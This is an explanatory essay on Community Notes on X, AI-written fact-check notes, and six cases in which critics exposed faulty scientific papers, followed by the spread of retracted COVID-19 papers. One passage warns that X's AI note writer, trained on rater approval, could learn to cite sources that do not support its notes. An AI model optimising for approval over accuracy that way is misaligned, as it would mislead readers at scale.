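The delay greatly limits how much a note can reduce a post's spread. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached. But Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Preventing 46% of the remaining 20% would reduce the post's total spread by only about 9%.

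Most misleading posts on X never get a visible note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that had prompted users to ask Grok, X's AI assistant, questions such as "is this true?" Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed one on 3.3%. The rates were slightly higher for posts about health (21.7% and 4.7%) and about science, climate and the environment (18.3% and 4.3%).

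Many of these posts didn't need correcting, since Grok judged about half of those on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Among the posts it judged false, 7.0% had a visible note. Grok makes mistakes, but Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which its verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 58% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59% of the time. Unless Grok's errors were far more common than that suggests, the great majority of the false posts went uncorrected. (Grok usually answered within about a minute, although only the people reading the replies would see its answer.)

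Community Notes also can't reassure people who doubt an accurate post, such as one about a vaccine. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them because under its rules only notes that call a post misleading can appear. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm true claims either. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true".

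### What agreement protects and what it costs

Requiring agreement between opposing sides lets a minority of raters block a false note that the majority likes by rating it unhelpful. But the minority can block an accurate note in the same way. When one political side believes a false claim about a vaccine, a correct note may get support only from the other side, and the model cannot distinguish it from propaganda. The rule therefore works best for false claims that both sides will admit are false.

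Political disagreement only partly explains why so few notes appear. Between November 2025 and August 2026, X displayed 91,670 of 857,256 notes, or about 11%. Laprevotte also examined 529,847 notes that passed every check in a reconstruction of the main scoring model except the helpfulness threshold. About a third of them would have passed that too with more ratings like the ones they already had. Too few ratings, rather than one-sided support, held these notes back, and most such notes stop attracting ratings within a few days.

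To publish more of them, Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when its support is at least as strong, on both sides, as that of five notes X has already published. Over the same period this would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670. X sometimes asks randomly chosen volunteers to rate notes, which gives a fairer sample than people who came across the post themselves. These volunteers found the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X had published. A looser version of the rule, without a safeguard against one more hostile rating, would have added 139,019 notes, which scored 83%. More coverage therefore costs some quality, though less than one might fear. (The volunteers judged helpfulness, which Wu and colleagues' results suggest is an imperfect guide to accuracy.)

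A rule that lets each side withhold approval also gives organised groups a way to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a volunteer's note correcting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. The note became visible about three hours after it was written. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it was no longer visible. The ratings might have changed anyway, but the magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

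*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that, in computer simulations, coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes almost unaffected. Making notes easier to publish would not solve this, because in Laprevotte's tests the more permissive rule made it harder for hostile accounts to suppress notes but easier for friendly ones to promote them.

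### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI accounts write notes, while people continued to rate them. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of the first seven months by the R Street Institute, a think tank, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote.

Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of posts, because AI accounts can write only about posts that users have already flagged. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes.

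The AI's notes still received better ratings from people on the left, in the centre and on the right. Their advantage was especially clear on health and medicine and on pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are easy to find. Fewer of the AI's notes appeared, mainly because it had to wait for users to flag a post. Its notes therefore arrived later and collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the scoring model penalises notes with few ratings. Raters also complained more often that the AI's notes were unnecessary, frequently because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

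X has since built its own AI writer, which has quickly become the main source of notes. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes displayed daily rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had notes only from AI accounts, so many of these posts might otherwise have gone uncorrected.

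Speed has improved less. The AI writer is often the first to propose a note, but people still have to rate it, and R Street found that AI and human notes both waited a median of roughly six hours for a verdict. Since February 2026 an AI model has also drafted "collaborative" notes, which it revises when volunteers suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the suggestions made these notes more helpful, but X displayed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

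Most of these figures measure success by raters' approval, and X trains its AI writer on what raters have found helpful. The writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. If raters overlook sources that don't support a note, as Wu and colleagues suspect, a system trained on their ratings could learn to cite such sources. When one AI writer produces half of the visible notes, a mistake in how it reads medical studies could recur across thousands of posts, whereas volunteers would make more varied mistakes.

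Some evidence also suggests that AI models can be more careful than volunteers. Wu and colleagues gave several models the sources that people had used in notes that raters found helpful. The best model represented the sources faithfully in 89% of its notes, compared with 75% of the human notes, though another AI model judged the faithfulness. Three people also compared 100 pairs of notes without knowing who had written them, and they preferred those by the strongest AI system tested 87% of the time.

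### Where the corrections come from

Many notes depend on the work of professionals. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of this. In one, notes on claims that fact-checkers had already documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. In the other, volunteers were quicker than professionals but tended to build on their work. AI writers rely on professional sources even more. In Li and Bakker's experiment, 3.9% of the AI's notes linked to the fact-checking site Snopes and 7.7% to the news agency Reuters, compared with 0.7% and 1.6% of the human notes. People were more likely than the AI to link to other posts on X.

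Raters choose which corrections appear, and volunteers or AI writers match a post to an existing source, but they seldom have to establish a medical fact themselves. Comparing crowds with experts is therefore partly a comparison of two ways to distribute the same expert work. This may matter for Meta, which ended its outside fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced notes, if fewer professionals are paid to do the research that the notes link to.

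Notes are also likely to be weakest when a claim is new. Wu and colleagues found that misleading health posts surge around outbreaks, vaccine decisions and policy disputes. In the first hours of such an event, health agencies and fact-checkers may have published nothing that answers the claim, so a volunteer trying to correct it would have no good source to link to.

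## Cases in which public criticism exposed a faulty claim

Six well-documented cases show how critics found a fault and why a journal acted, while statistics on comments and retractions show only how often public criticism comes before a correction. The cases range from cloned stem cells in 2005 to an economic history paper that a journal retracted in December 2026. In five, a leading journal had already published the claim when outsiders found the fault. In the sixth, a journal published a proof in number theory even though critics had already found fault with it.

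### Cloned stem cells in Seoul

In May 2005 Hwang Woo-suk, a cloning researcher at Seoul National University, reported in *Science* that his laboratory had made eleven lines of embryonic stem cells, each genetically matched to a different patient. Doctors hoped to grow such cells into tissue that the patient's immune system would accept. A year earlier the laboratory had reported making one line from 242 human eggs. The eleven new lines reportedly took 185 eggs, about 17 each, which made the method look practical. *Science*'s referees had approved both papers, and the South Korean government named Hwang the country's first "Supreme Scientist".

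The first doubts came from a former member of the laboratory, who wrote within weeks of publication to *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the television network MBC. Its journalists obtained some of the cells for DNA tests. The first episode, in November, covered how the laboratory had acquired its eggs. Viewers were so angry at this attack on a national hero that almost all the advertisers pulled out. On 4 December MBC apologised for the way its reporters had pressed a witness and postponed the episode about the cells.

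An anonymous user of BRIC, a website where Korean biologists find jobs and share news, pointed out that some photographs in the online supplement to Hwang's stem cell paper appeared twice, labeled as different cell lines. Readers there and on another forum, DC Inside, soon found more duplicates. Someone then examined the DNA fingerprints, the paper's main evidence that the stem cells matched the patients. A DNA fingerprint is a graph whose peaks show the lengths of certain repeated stretches of DNA. Two samples from one person produce peaks in the same places, but the peak heights and background noise differ slightly each time the test is run. In Hwang's paper, some traces from patients' own cells and from the stem cells supposedly made from them matched even in height and noise, which suggested that both traces came from a single sample.

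*Science*'s editors at first thought the duplicate photographs had been submitted by mistake, when they asked for sharper images after accepting the paper. If so, the referees never saw the duplicates. But the referees did have the DNA fingerprints, as did everyone who had read the supplement in the previous six months. The forum users had no more evidence than these readers, but they had a reason to be suspicious.

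Forum users could show that the pictures were wrong, but not what was in the laboratory's dishes. The university investigated that after some of its own professors called for an inquiry. By the end of December, its panel had found that the data for eleven cell lines came from only two, neither of which matched any patient. The DNA fingerprints in the paper matched because someone had split the patients' own cells between two tubes. In January the panel found that the 2004 paper was also false. *Science* retracted both papers on 12 January 2006, less than eight months after the second appeared and 38 days after the first forum post.

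### A bacterium that was supposed to live on arsenic

On 2 December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow on arsenic in place of phosphorus and build arsenic into its DNA. All known life needs phosphorus, so NASA, which had funded the work, announced it at a press conference as a discovery that would affect the search for life elsewhere. *USA Today* obtained the three referees' reports in 2013 and found that they had been favourable.

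Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, criticised the paper on her blog two days later. The growth medium was supposed to lack phosphorus, but the paper's own measurements showed about 3 micromoles of phosphate per litre, from impurities in the other ingredients. If a bacterium contains about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ moles of phosphorus, the 3 × 10⁻⁹ moles in a millilitre of medium are enough for about ten million cells, roughly the number the arsenic cultures produced. Redfield also objected that the team had not cleaned the DNA properly before testing it, so the arsenic might have been stuck to the outside.

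Alex Bradley, a geochemist then at Harvard, added an argument from textbook chemistry in a guest post on another blog. The links that arsenic would form in a DNA chain break quickly in water. The team's DNA had been in water during extraction and still came out in long pieces, so phosphorus must have been holding it together.

Redfield and Bradley worked from the published paper, so their only advantage over the referees was expertise in the relevant fields. Wolfe-Simon declined to answer the blogs and told the science writer Carl Zimmer that discussion should go through peer review, as the paper had. *Science* published eight critical comments and a reply in 2011. Meanwhile, Redfield grew the bacterium herself and posted her results as she went. In July 2012 *Science* published two studies, one of them by Redfield with colleagues at Princeton. Redfield's team found no arsenic bound into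 the carefully washed DNA, and the other team found that the bacterium would not grow without some phosphate.

Specialists considered the matter closed after that, but the paper stayed in the literature for another thirteen years. *Science* had normally reserved retraction for misconduct, and nobody had accused this team of any. In July 2025 its editors retracted the paper on the broader ground that the experiments did not support the main conclusion. The authors objected and stood by their data. The first sound argument against the paper came two days after publication, the first experimental evidence against it after nineteen months, and the retraction after nearly fifteen years.

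### Stem cells from an acid bath

In January 2014 Haruko Obokata, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and her colleagues published two papers in *Nature* on what they called STAP cells. They reported that half an hour in weak acid turned blood cells from newborn mice into cells that could form any tissue. The established method required inserting genes, so this would have been a much simpler method, and other laboratories could try it immediately.

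Within about a week of *Nature* publishing Haruko Obokata's STAP cell papers in January 2014, PubPeer users and Japanese bloggers noticed that someone had pasted a lane from one gel into the image of another. In March a blogger matched pictures in one of the papers to Obokata's doctoral thesis, where they showed cells made by a different method, squeezing them through narrow glass tubes. *Nature*'s referees would have had no particular reason to read the thesis.

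Meanwhile Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, invited scientists to report on his blog whether the recipe worked for them. Almost all of the reported results were failures. One laboratory's failure is weak evidence, because its staff may have mishandled the cells. But suppose that a competent laboratory would fail 60% of the time even if the method worked. Ten independent failures in a row would then happen only 0.6% of the time. These failures weren't fully independent, since everyone followed the same published instructions, which might have left out a crucial step. If the laboratories had kept their failures private, the pattern would have taken years to become visible.

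RIKEN's investigators concluded on 1 April that Obokata had committed misconduct in the gel image and the pictures from the thesis. *Nature* retracted both papers on 2 July, five months after publication. That December a second RIKEN committee reported that the supposed STAP cells had almost certainly been ordinary embryonic stem cells. Takaho Endo, a RIKEN researcher, analysed gene data that the team had made public and found that some cells carried an extra copy of chromosome 8. Mice with that defect die before birth, so the cells could not have come from newborn mice, but the defect is common in stem cells that laboratories have kept for a long time.

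*Nature*'s editors wrote that neither they nor the referees could have detected the fatal problems. That is fair for the thesis pictures but less so for the gel. Obokata had sent an earlier version to *Science* in 2012, and one of that journal's referees had noticed the joined lanes, according to referee reports that Retraction Watch published in 2014. *Science* rejected the manuscript, but its referees' comments were confidential, so *Nature*'s referees had to start from scratch. Open reports would have spared them this repeated work, as Arvan and colleagues argue.

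Yoshiki Sasai, a senior co-author, killed himself that August, after the exposure. RIKEN had blamed him for poor supervision but cleared him of misconduct.

### A hospital database that nobody could inspect

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 people in hospital with COVID-19, which reported that those given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. The company said it had collected them from 671 hospitals on six continents. Three days after publication, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial.

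Statisticians and doctors began to check the paper's figures against what they already knew. James Watson, a statistician at a research unit in Bangkok, organised an open letter that went online on 28 May with more than a hundred signatures. The signatories pointed out that the study's African patients would have made up about a quarter of the continent's known cases and 40% of its deaths, and that few African hospitals kept such detailed electronic records. They also found it odd that patients on different continents were so alike, since rates of smoking and heart disease vary widely between countries.

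Journalists at *The Guardian* in Australia found that the study counted 73 Australian COVID-19 deaths up to 21 April, when official figures showed only 67 in the whole country. Surgisphere replied that it had wrongly counted an Asian hospital as Australian. The authors corrected the table and kept their conclusion.

A hospital recorded in the wrong place could explain the six extra deaths but not the other anomalies, and people had begun to ask whether Surgisphere's database existed. The three authors from outside the company commissioned an audit, but Surgisphere refused to share the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The three withdrew the paper on 4 June, thirteen days after it was published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data the same day.

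Referees could have made the Australian comparison in a few minutes, and they did not need the raw data to ask whether African hospitals kept such records. They also had less time than usual because journals were rushing pandemic research into print. But the three outside authors had not seen the raw data either, so everyone from the co-authors to the World Health Organization was relying on one company's word. *The Lancet* has since required more than one author to have accessed and verified the data. No institution ever established what was in the database. The paper was retracted because its authors could not show that the evidence was real, and proving fabrication would have been much harder.

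### A proof that few people could follow

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor, where *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide any of the three, called *d*, is usually much larger than *c*. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so *d* is 330. Occasionally *c* is larger, as in 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3 and *d* is 6. According to the conjecture, for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many such sums have *c* greater than *d*¹⁺ᵋ. If ε is 0.2, the threshold for 1 + 8 = 9 is 6 to the power 1.2, or about 8.6, so this sum is one of the exceptions.

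In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling some 500 pages that presented a proof of the abc conjecture. The proof rested on his new inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which almost nobody else understood. That autumn two mathematicians, Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh, showed that one statement in the fourth paper contradicted known examples, and Mochizuki revised it. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that the author is responsible for convincing them.

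Five years after Shinichi Mochizuki posted his claimed proof of the abc conjecture, most specialists were still unconvinced. In December 2017, when Japanese newspapers reported that a journal was about to accept his papers, several of them discussed the proof on the blog of Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago. They had got stuck at the same place, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. One of them was Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who won a Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, the following year. In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, of Goethe University Frankfurt, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the corollary with Mochizuki. They were convinced afterward that its proof had a real gap, and published their reasons that September.

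Very roughly, Mochizuki compares two copies of the same number system in which a certain quantity has different sizes, and obtains a bound from the comparison. Scholze and Stix argued that the bound appears only if one loses track of the scale used in each copy, like comparing a bill in dollars with the same bill in yen and drawing a conclusion from the difference in the numbers. When they used a consistent scale, the inequality held trivially and implied nothing about *a*, *b* and *c*. Mochizuki answered that the copies have to stay separate, and that merging them removes the feature that makes the theory work.

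Mochizuki was then chief editor of *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal published by his institute. Other editors handled the submission without him, announced the papers' acceptance in 2020, and published them in 2021. Acceptance changed few minds elsewhere. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit described the proof's defenders as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham, and said that other mathematicians had moved on. The dispute has also affected mathematicians who took no part in it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that researchers in anabelian geometry, the field behind Mochizuki's theory, are trying to stop the conflict from overshadowing their subject.

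The verdict against Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture rests on fewer independent judgements than it seems to. Only a handful of mathematicians have worked through the disputed step, and most of the others reasonably trust Scholze and Stix. The better evidence against the proof is that many able readers tried for years to understand the step, and none outside Mochizuki's circle could explain it to the others.

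The two sides had not settled the dispute by December 2026. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, rejects the objections of Scholze and Stix but argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete for another reason. In Joshi's account, the proof needs many distinct versions of the same arithmetic, and the theorem Mochizuki relies on does not produce them in a usable form. Joshi offers a theory meant to supply them, but neither side has adopted it. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still treats the objections as misunderstandings.

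Computer verification may resolve the dispute over Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, software checks every step of a proof, so an author can't skip a step that seems obvious. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, reports the first stages of translating the theory into Lean, including a skeleton of the step to Corollary 3.12. A skeleton does not settle the dispute, because it can leave the disputed part as an assumption. Critics could check a complete translation in minutes.

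The conjecture itself may be settled before that happens. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with a great deal of help from the company's AI model Claude, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). When the article appeared the next day, they had released Lean statements of their results but not yet the proofs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also built with Claude, had passed a Lean check less than three weeks earlier. A proof by another route would show that the conjecture is true, but not whether Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it.

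### Managers, archives and a computer font

In 2019 the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published a paper by Michela Giorcelli of the University of California, Los Angeles, on an American programme that trained Italian managers after the Second World War. Giorcelli reported that firms that sent managers to the United States had longer-lasting productivity gains than firms that only bought American machinery, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times.

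The argument depended on Giorcelli's claim that unexpected budget cuts had limited the programme to five provinces (Vicenza, Pisa, Monza, Salerno and Palermo). Similar firms in other provinces had applied and missed out, so comparing the two groups came close to a randomised experiment. Ansell (2026) writes in *Performing the Social Sciences* that economists usually attack such a design by looking for reasons the two groups might have differed beforehand. Critics who do this take for granted that the programme's records exist.

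Davide Cantoni, an economic historian at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, began to doubt the work after hearing Giorcelli present a different paper at a seminar in 2023. He told the Italian newspaper Il Post (*C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico*, 2026) that the results had looked perfect, though he did not suspect anyone of inventing data at the time. He then read the 2019 paper, doubted it too, and went to the three archives it cited.

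Cantoni (2026), in a comment that shares the original paper's title, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, reports that he found no sign that the programme was limited to five provinces and could not locate the records on the firms. The programme also seems to have sent about 360 people to America, not 1,275. A referee who knew Italian local government might have spotted one of the problems from the manuscript, because Monza did not become a province until 2004, but finding the rest required visits to archives.

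When the journal asked for a response, Giorcelli sent images of documents that she said were typed in the 1950s. Cantoni noticed that the quotation marks were curly and that the text lined up at both margins, which ordinary typewriters of the time could not do. Those machines gave every letter the same width, but in one image the number of characters varied from line to line. Each letter also had exactly the same small flaws wherever it appeared, though on a real machine they would vary with the ribbon and the force of each keystroke. Ansell quotes Cantoni's finding that the letter shapes match "1942 Report", a free computer font released in 2001 that imitates old type.

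The journal then made checks that outsiders could not have made as easily. It hired a font specialist, who found digital-era text in nine of the ten images and thought someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor found the originals of two of the images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had sent. UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, reported these details from the retraction notice of 1 December 2026 in *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction. UCLA would not comment on the retraction and has announced no finding about her conduct.

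More than seven years passed between publication and retraction. The journal's inquiry, which began in early 2025, took nearly two of them. During that time readers had no warning. Cantoni was a volunteer not chosen by any editor, but he worked through the journal, so the scrutiny was public only in a limited sense until the comment appeared. Economists, mostly on X, then began checking Giorcelli's other papers, and Il Post reports that they found more inconsistencies. She had not responded by 7 December, and nobody has yet checked those complaints as thoroughly as the journal checked Cantoni's.

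The Brazilian economist Leo Monasterio (2026), in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli*, points out that shared data and code would not have helped, because the analysis could run perfectly on data from records that did not exist. He had admired the paper and admits that he wanted to believe its message. Monasterio expects cheating to move towards archives and privately collected data now that AI tools can check statistics easily. That seems likely. A journal could respond by asking for photographs of a few randomly chosen sources before publication, when an author has had less time to fabricate them.

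### What the critics had that referees lacked

| Claim | First public critics | Time until public criticism | What happened to the paper | Who confirmed the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hwang's eleven cell lines | Anonymous users of a biologists' forum | 6½ months | Retracted after 8 months | Seoul National University |
| Arsenic in DNA | A microbiologist on her blog | 2 days | Retracted after nearly 15 years | Two laboratories |
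| STAP cells | PubPeer users and bloggers | About a week | Retracted after 5 months | RIKEN |
| Surgisphere's patients | Statisticians, doctors and journalists | Under a week | Retracted after 13 days | Nobody, since the company withheld the data |
| Proof of abc | Number theorists on blogs | About 5 years after posting | Published in 2021 | Nobody |
| Giorcelli's managers | An economic historian | Over 7 years | Retracted as the criticism appeared | The journal and a font specialist |

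In all six cases, individual critics found the problem, rather than many people's judgments being combined, and most of them had specialist training. Redfield and Knoepfler ran laboratories in the relevant fields, and Scholze is one of the world's leading number theorists. The Korean forum was closest to the popular idea of an anonymous crowd, but it was a forum for biologists.

These critics relied less on special access to information than one might expect. The Korean biologists and Redfield worked mostly from what the authors had published. Others used public material outside the manuscript, such as an old thesis or a count of deaths in Australia, and Cantoni went further and spent time in archives. A referee could in principle have done any of this, but a reader who already suspects something will open an author's thesis first, while a referee with a few hours has no particular reason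 to open it.

Suspicion played a large part in exposing these claims, and it often arose from something other than careful reading. The Korean forum users were following a national scandal that an insider had started. Cantoni had attended a seminar whose results were too neat. The claims about arsenic, stem cells and hydroxychloroquine were so striking that thousands of specialists had a motive to check them.

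Once someone had found a fault, how quickly others agreed depended on how easily they could check it. The Korean case was over in weeks because anyone can see that two photographs are the same. The objection about phosphate needed laboratory work before everyone accepted it. Few people can check the proof of the abc conjecture, and the dispute over it is still open. In the Giorcelli case, the early evidence was hard to check and the later evidence was easy. Readers must either trust Cantoni that records are missing from three archives or visit the archives themselves, but they can compare the typed letters with a computer font at home.

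### Who had to act

Public critics can't seize samples, question laboratory staff or withdraw a paper. Seoul National University could test Hwang's cells, and RIKEN could examine what remained in Obokata's freezer. But such institutions have reason to find as little as possible, because the accused work for them and their own reputation is at stake. Publicity probably helps to counter that. In Seoul, the professors' petition came a few days after the forum posts. Mochizuki's proof also appeared in a journal that belonged to his own institute, and critics had no way to force another review.

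Rules can also hinder action on faulty papers. UCLA normally investigates misconduct only within six years of the event, according to the Daily Bruin, though it makes exceptions, such as when a researcher has cited the disputed work again more recently. A 2019 paper whose faults became public in 2026 falls outside that limit unless an exception applies. *Science* left a refuted paper unretracted for thirteen years because of its editors' view of what retractions were for.

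Journals have tried to learn from such cases, with mixed results. After the Hwang affair, an outside committee advised *Science* to give extra scrutiny to papers likely to attract intense public interest. Four years later, the journal accepted the arsenic paper, which fit that description, on three favourable reviews.

### The cases that nobody collects

Six successes are a poor guide to how often public criticism works, because each is famous for having succeeded. If a thousand papers with fatal faults appeared in a year, six dramatic examples would be easy to find whether public critics exposed 600 of them or ten. If they exposed only ten, 99% of the faulty papers would remain unexposed.

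Wrong accusations are missing from these cases for a similar reason. If critics attacked a hundred papers and were right about thirty, the thirty retractions would be remembered, while most of the seventy mistaken charges would remain as unresolved comments that only the papers' authors remember. Someone who studied only the retractions would conclude that critics are nearly always right.

Referees' successes are also missing from the public record. The STAP manuscript is a rare exception because a leak showed that referees at *Science* had rejected it and that one had noticed the problem with the gel. Without the leak, the episode would look like a complete failure of journal review.

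Published criticism can expose a fault in a paper without affecting how often researchers cite it. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala followed the comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 on its own earlier papers. Most critics never get a comment into the journal that published the original paper. Yet researchers rarely cited these comments and went on citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had identified a substantive problem. The replicators and the original authors often disagreed about whether the original finding still stood.

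Ansell cites a 2025 article in *The Economist* that found only four retractions in the entire history of the five top economics journals. The journals may publish very little bad work, or few people may go back and read old papers. Only a check of randomly chosen papers, including those that drew little interest, could distinguish between these explanations.

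## Cases in which crowds erred or the verdict is disputed

Public criticism exposed problems with Hwang's stem cells and Surgisphere's database, but members of the public have also defended worthless papers and accused honest researchers of fraud. In some cases, one crowd accepted a claim while another used the same documents to refute it.

### Two retractions, read in opposite ways

*The Lancet* retracted the Surgisphere paper on hydroxychloroquine in June 2020. Many supporters of the drug, which President Donald Trump had promoted, took the retraction as proof that the journal had published the paper to hurt him. In October 2021 *Current Problems in Cardiology* published a paper by Jessica Rose and Peter McCullough that linked COVID-19 vaccines to heart inflammation. The journal removed it within two weeks, but vaccine opponents took the removal as a sign that the paper was right.

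*They Only Silence the Truth* (Abhari and Horvát, 2025) compared the two reactions using 1,723 tweets that linked to one of the papers. Two people read each tweet, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements, according to *How social media twists retracted COVID-19 papers, fueling mistrust in science* (Dolan, 2025). The two readers recorded whether the tweet repeated the paper's findings, mentioned flaws in its methods, or speculated about why the journal had published or retracted it.

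SciCommBites' *Retracted*, a summary of the study, reports that 99% of the posts about the vaccine paper before its removal repeated its findings uncritically, and most used them to argue against vaccination. The paper's supporters then either ignored the removal or called it censorship. Criticism of the hydroxychloroquine paper began before its retraction, and nearly every later post mentioned the retraction. More than half of those later posts questioned the motives behind publication, and 28% implied corruption in the media, medicine or the drug industry.

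A retraction cannot change the mind of someone who sees corruption in every retraction. Summarizing their work in *Controversial corrections*, Abhari and Horvát (2024) call this a catch-22 for publishers, who have to retract bad papers but lose trust when they do.

The people who attacked the hydroxychloroquine paper were right that it was unreliable, whatever their reasons. One of the scientists who publicised its flaws had promoted the drug. People who dislike a paper's conclusion are useful for finding its faults because they have a motive to look. They are much worse at judging papers they like, and a vote among people who share a preference mostly measures that preference.

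The cardiology journal made matters worse by promising in its notice to either explain the removal or reinstate the paper, then doing neither, as Abhari and Horvát wrote in late 2024. *The Lancet* had explained that nobody could verify the data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of politics from that of poor communication, because the retraction that people called censorship was also the unexplained one. It also covers only two famous papers, and only tweets that linked to them.

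People who share retracted papers may more often be unaware of the retraction than suspicious of it. *Retracted Articles about COVID-19 Vaccines Enable Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2023) classified 4,876 English-language tweets and retweets that mentioned nine vaccine papers after their retraction. About 27% were misleading. Of those, 86% shared the paper as if it still stood, and 14% attributed the retraction to political motives. One of the papers overstated the rate of heart inflammation 25-fold, at 1 in 1,000 doses, because the researchers counted 32,000 doses instead of 800,000. Warning labels on links to retracted papers could help people who don't know about the retraction, but could strengthen the suspicions of those who think it is a cover-up.

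A large audience can also miss a technical fault altogether. Haunschild and Bornmann (2021), in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, searched the tweets about three retracted COVID-19 papers for early warnings. They found some for the hydroxychloroquine paper and for a laboratory study of immune cells. The third paper compared surgical and cotton masks, and its authors had overlooked the smallest amount of virus their test could reliably detect. It drew 10,875 tweets. Before the retraction, only one used the phrase "limit of detection", and its author posted it the evening before, when the news was probably already out. (Someone may have raised the problem in other words, which this search would have missed.)

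### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap drug that kills parasitic worms. Early in the pandemic, researchers found that it stopped the new coronavirus in a laboratory dish, though at doses much higher than those approved for people, according to St George's (2021), a medical school in London. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a preprint describing a trial with 600 participants in which ivermectin appeared to cut deaths by more than 90%. No journal published the trial, but about thirty other studies cited it, and so did Pierre Kory, an American doctor who promoted the drug, in testimony to a US Senate committee.

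Supporters of ivermectin could point to many other favourable studies. One website pooled 29 of them and obtained a risk ratio of 0.33, according to *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022). That ratio means the drug seemed to cut the risk of bad outcomes by about two thirds.

Meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, and it fails when the studies err in the same direction. One very bad study can also distort the result greatly. Researchers usually average the logarithms of the risk ratios. Suppose an honest trial of a drug finds a risk ratio for death of 0.96, almost no effect, and a fabricated trial of equal weight finds 0.08. The logarithms are −0.04 and −2.53, their average is −1.28, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.28. A reader would conclude that the drug prevents 72% of deaths.

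Jack Lawrence, a student at St George's, exposed the Egyptian trial after a tutor set it as coursework. He noticed that its authors had copied most of the introduction from other sources and swapped in synonyms to disguise it, turning "severe acute respiratory syndrome" into "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". They had put their data online behind a password, which was "1234" according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*. Lawrence opened the file and found that the death totals did not match the preprint.

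Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* reports that the preprint listed four deaths among patients with mild or moderate illness who had standard treatment, but the data file contained none. The preprint listed two deaths among severely ill patients on ivermectin, but the file contained four. Both differences made the drug look better. Almost half of the recorded deaths came before the trial's supposed start date. Nick Brown, one of the inventors of the GRIM test, found blocks of copied patient records that included the same misspelling of "cough". The preprint server withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, the day after Grftr News sent it these findings.

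The correction did not reduce demand for the drug. Before the pandemic, American pharmacies filled about 3,600 ivermectin prescriptions a week, and in a peak week in January 2021 they filled 39,000, according to an advisory from South Carolina's public health department (South Carolina DPH, 2021). In the week ending 13 August, a month after the withdrawal, they filled more than 88,000. COVID-19 cases were rising that summer, so the withdrawal may have discouraged some people, but most of those who wanted the drug either had not heard of the withdrawal or did not care.

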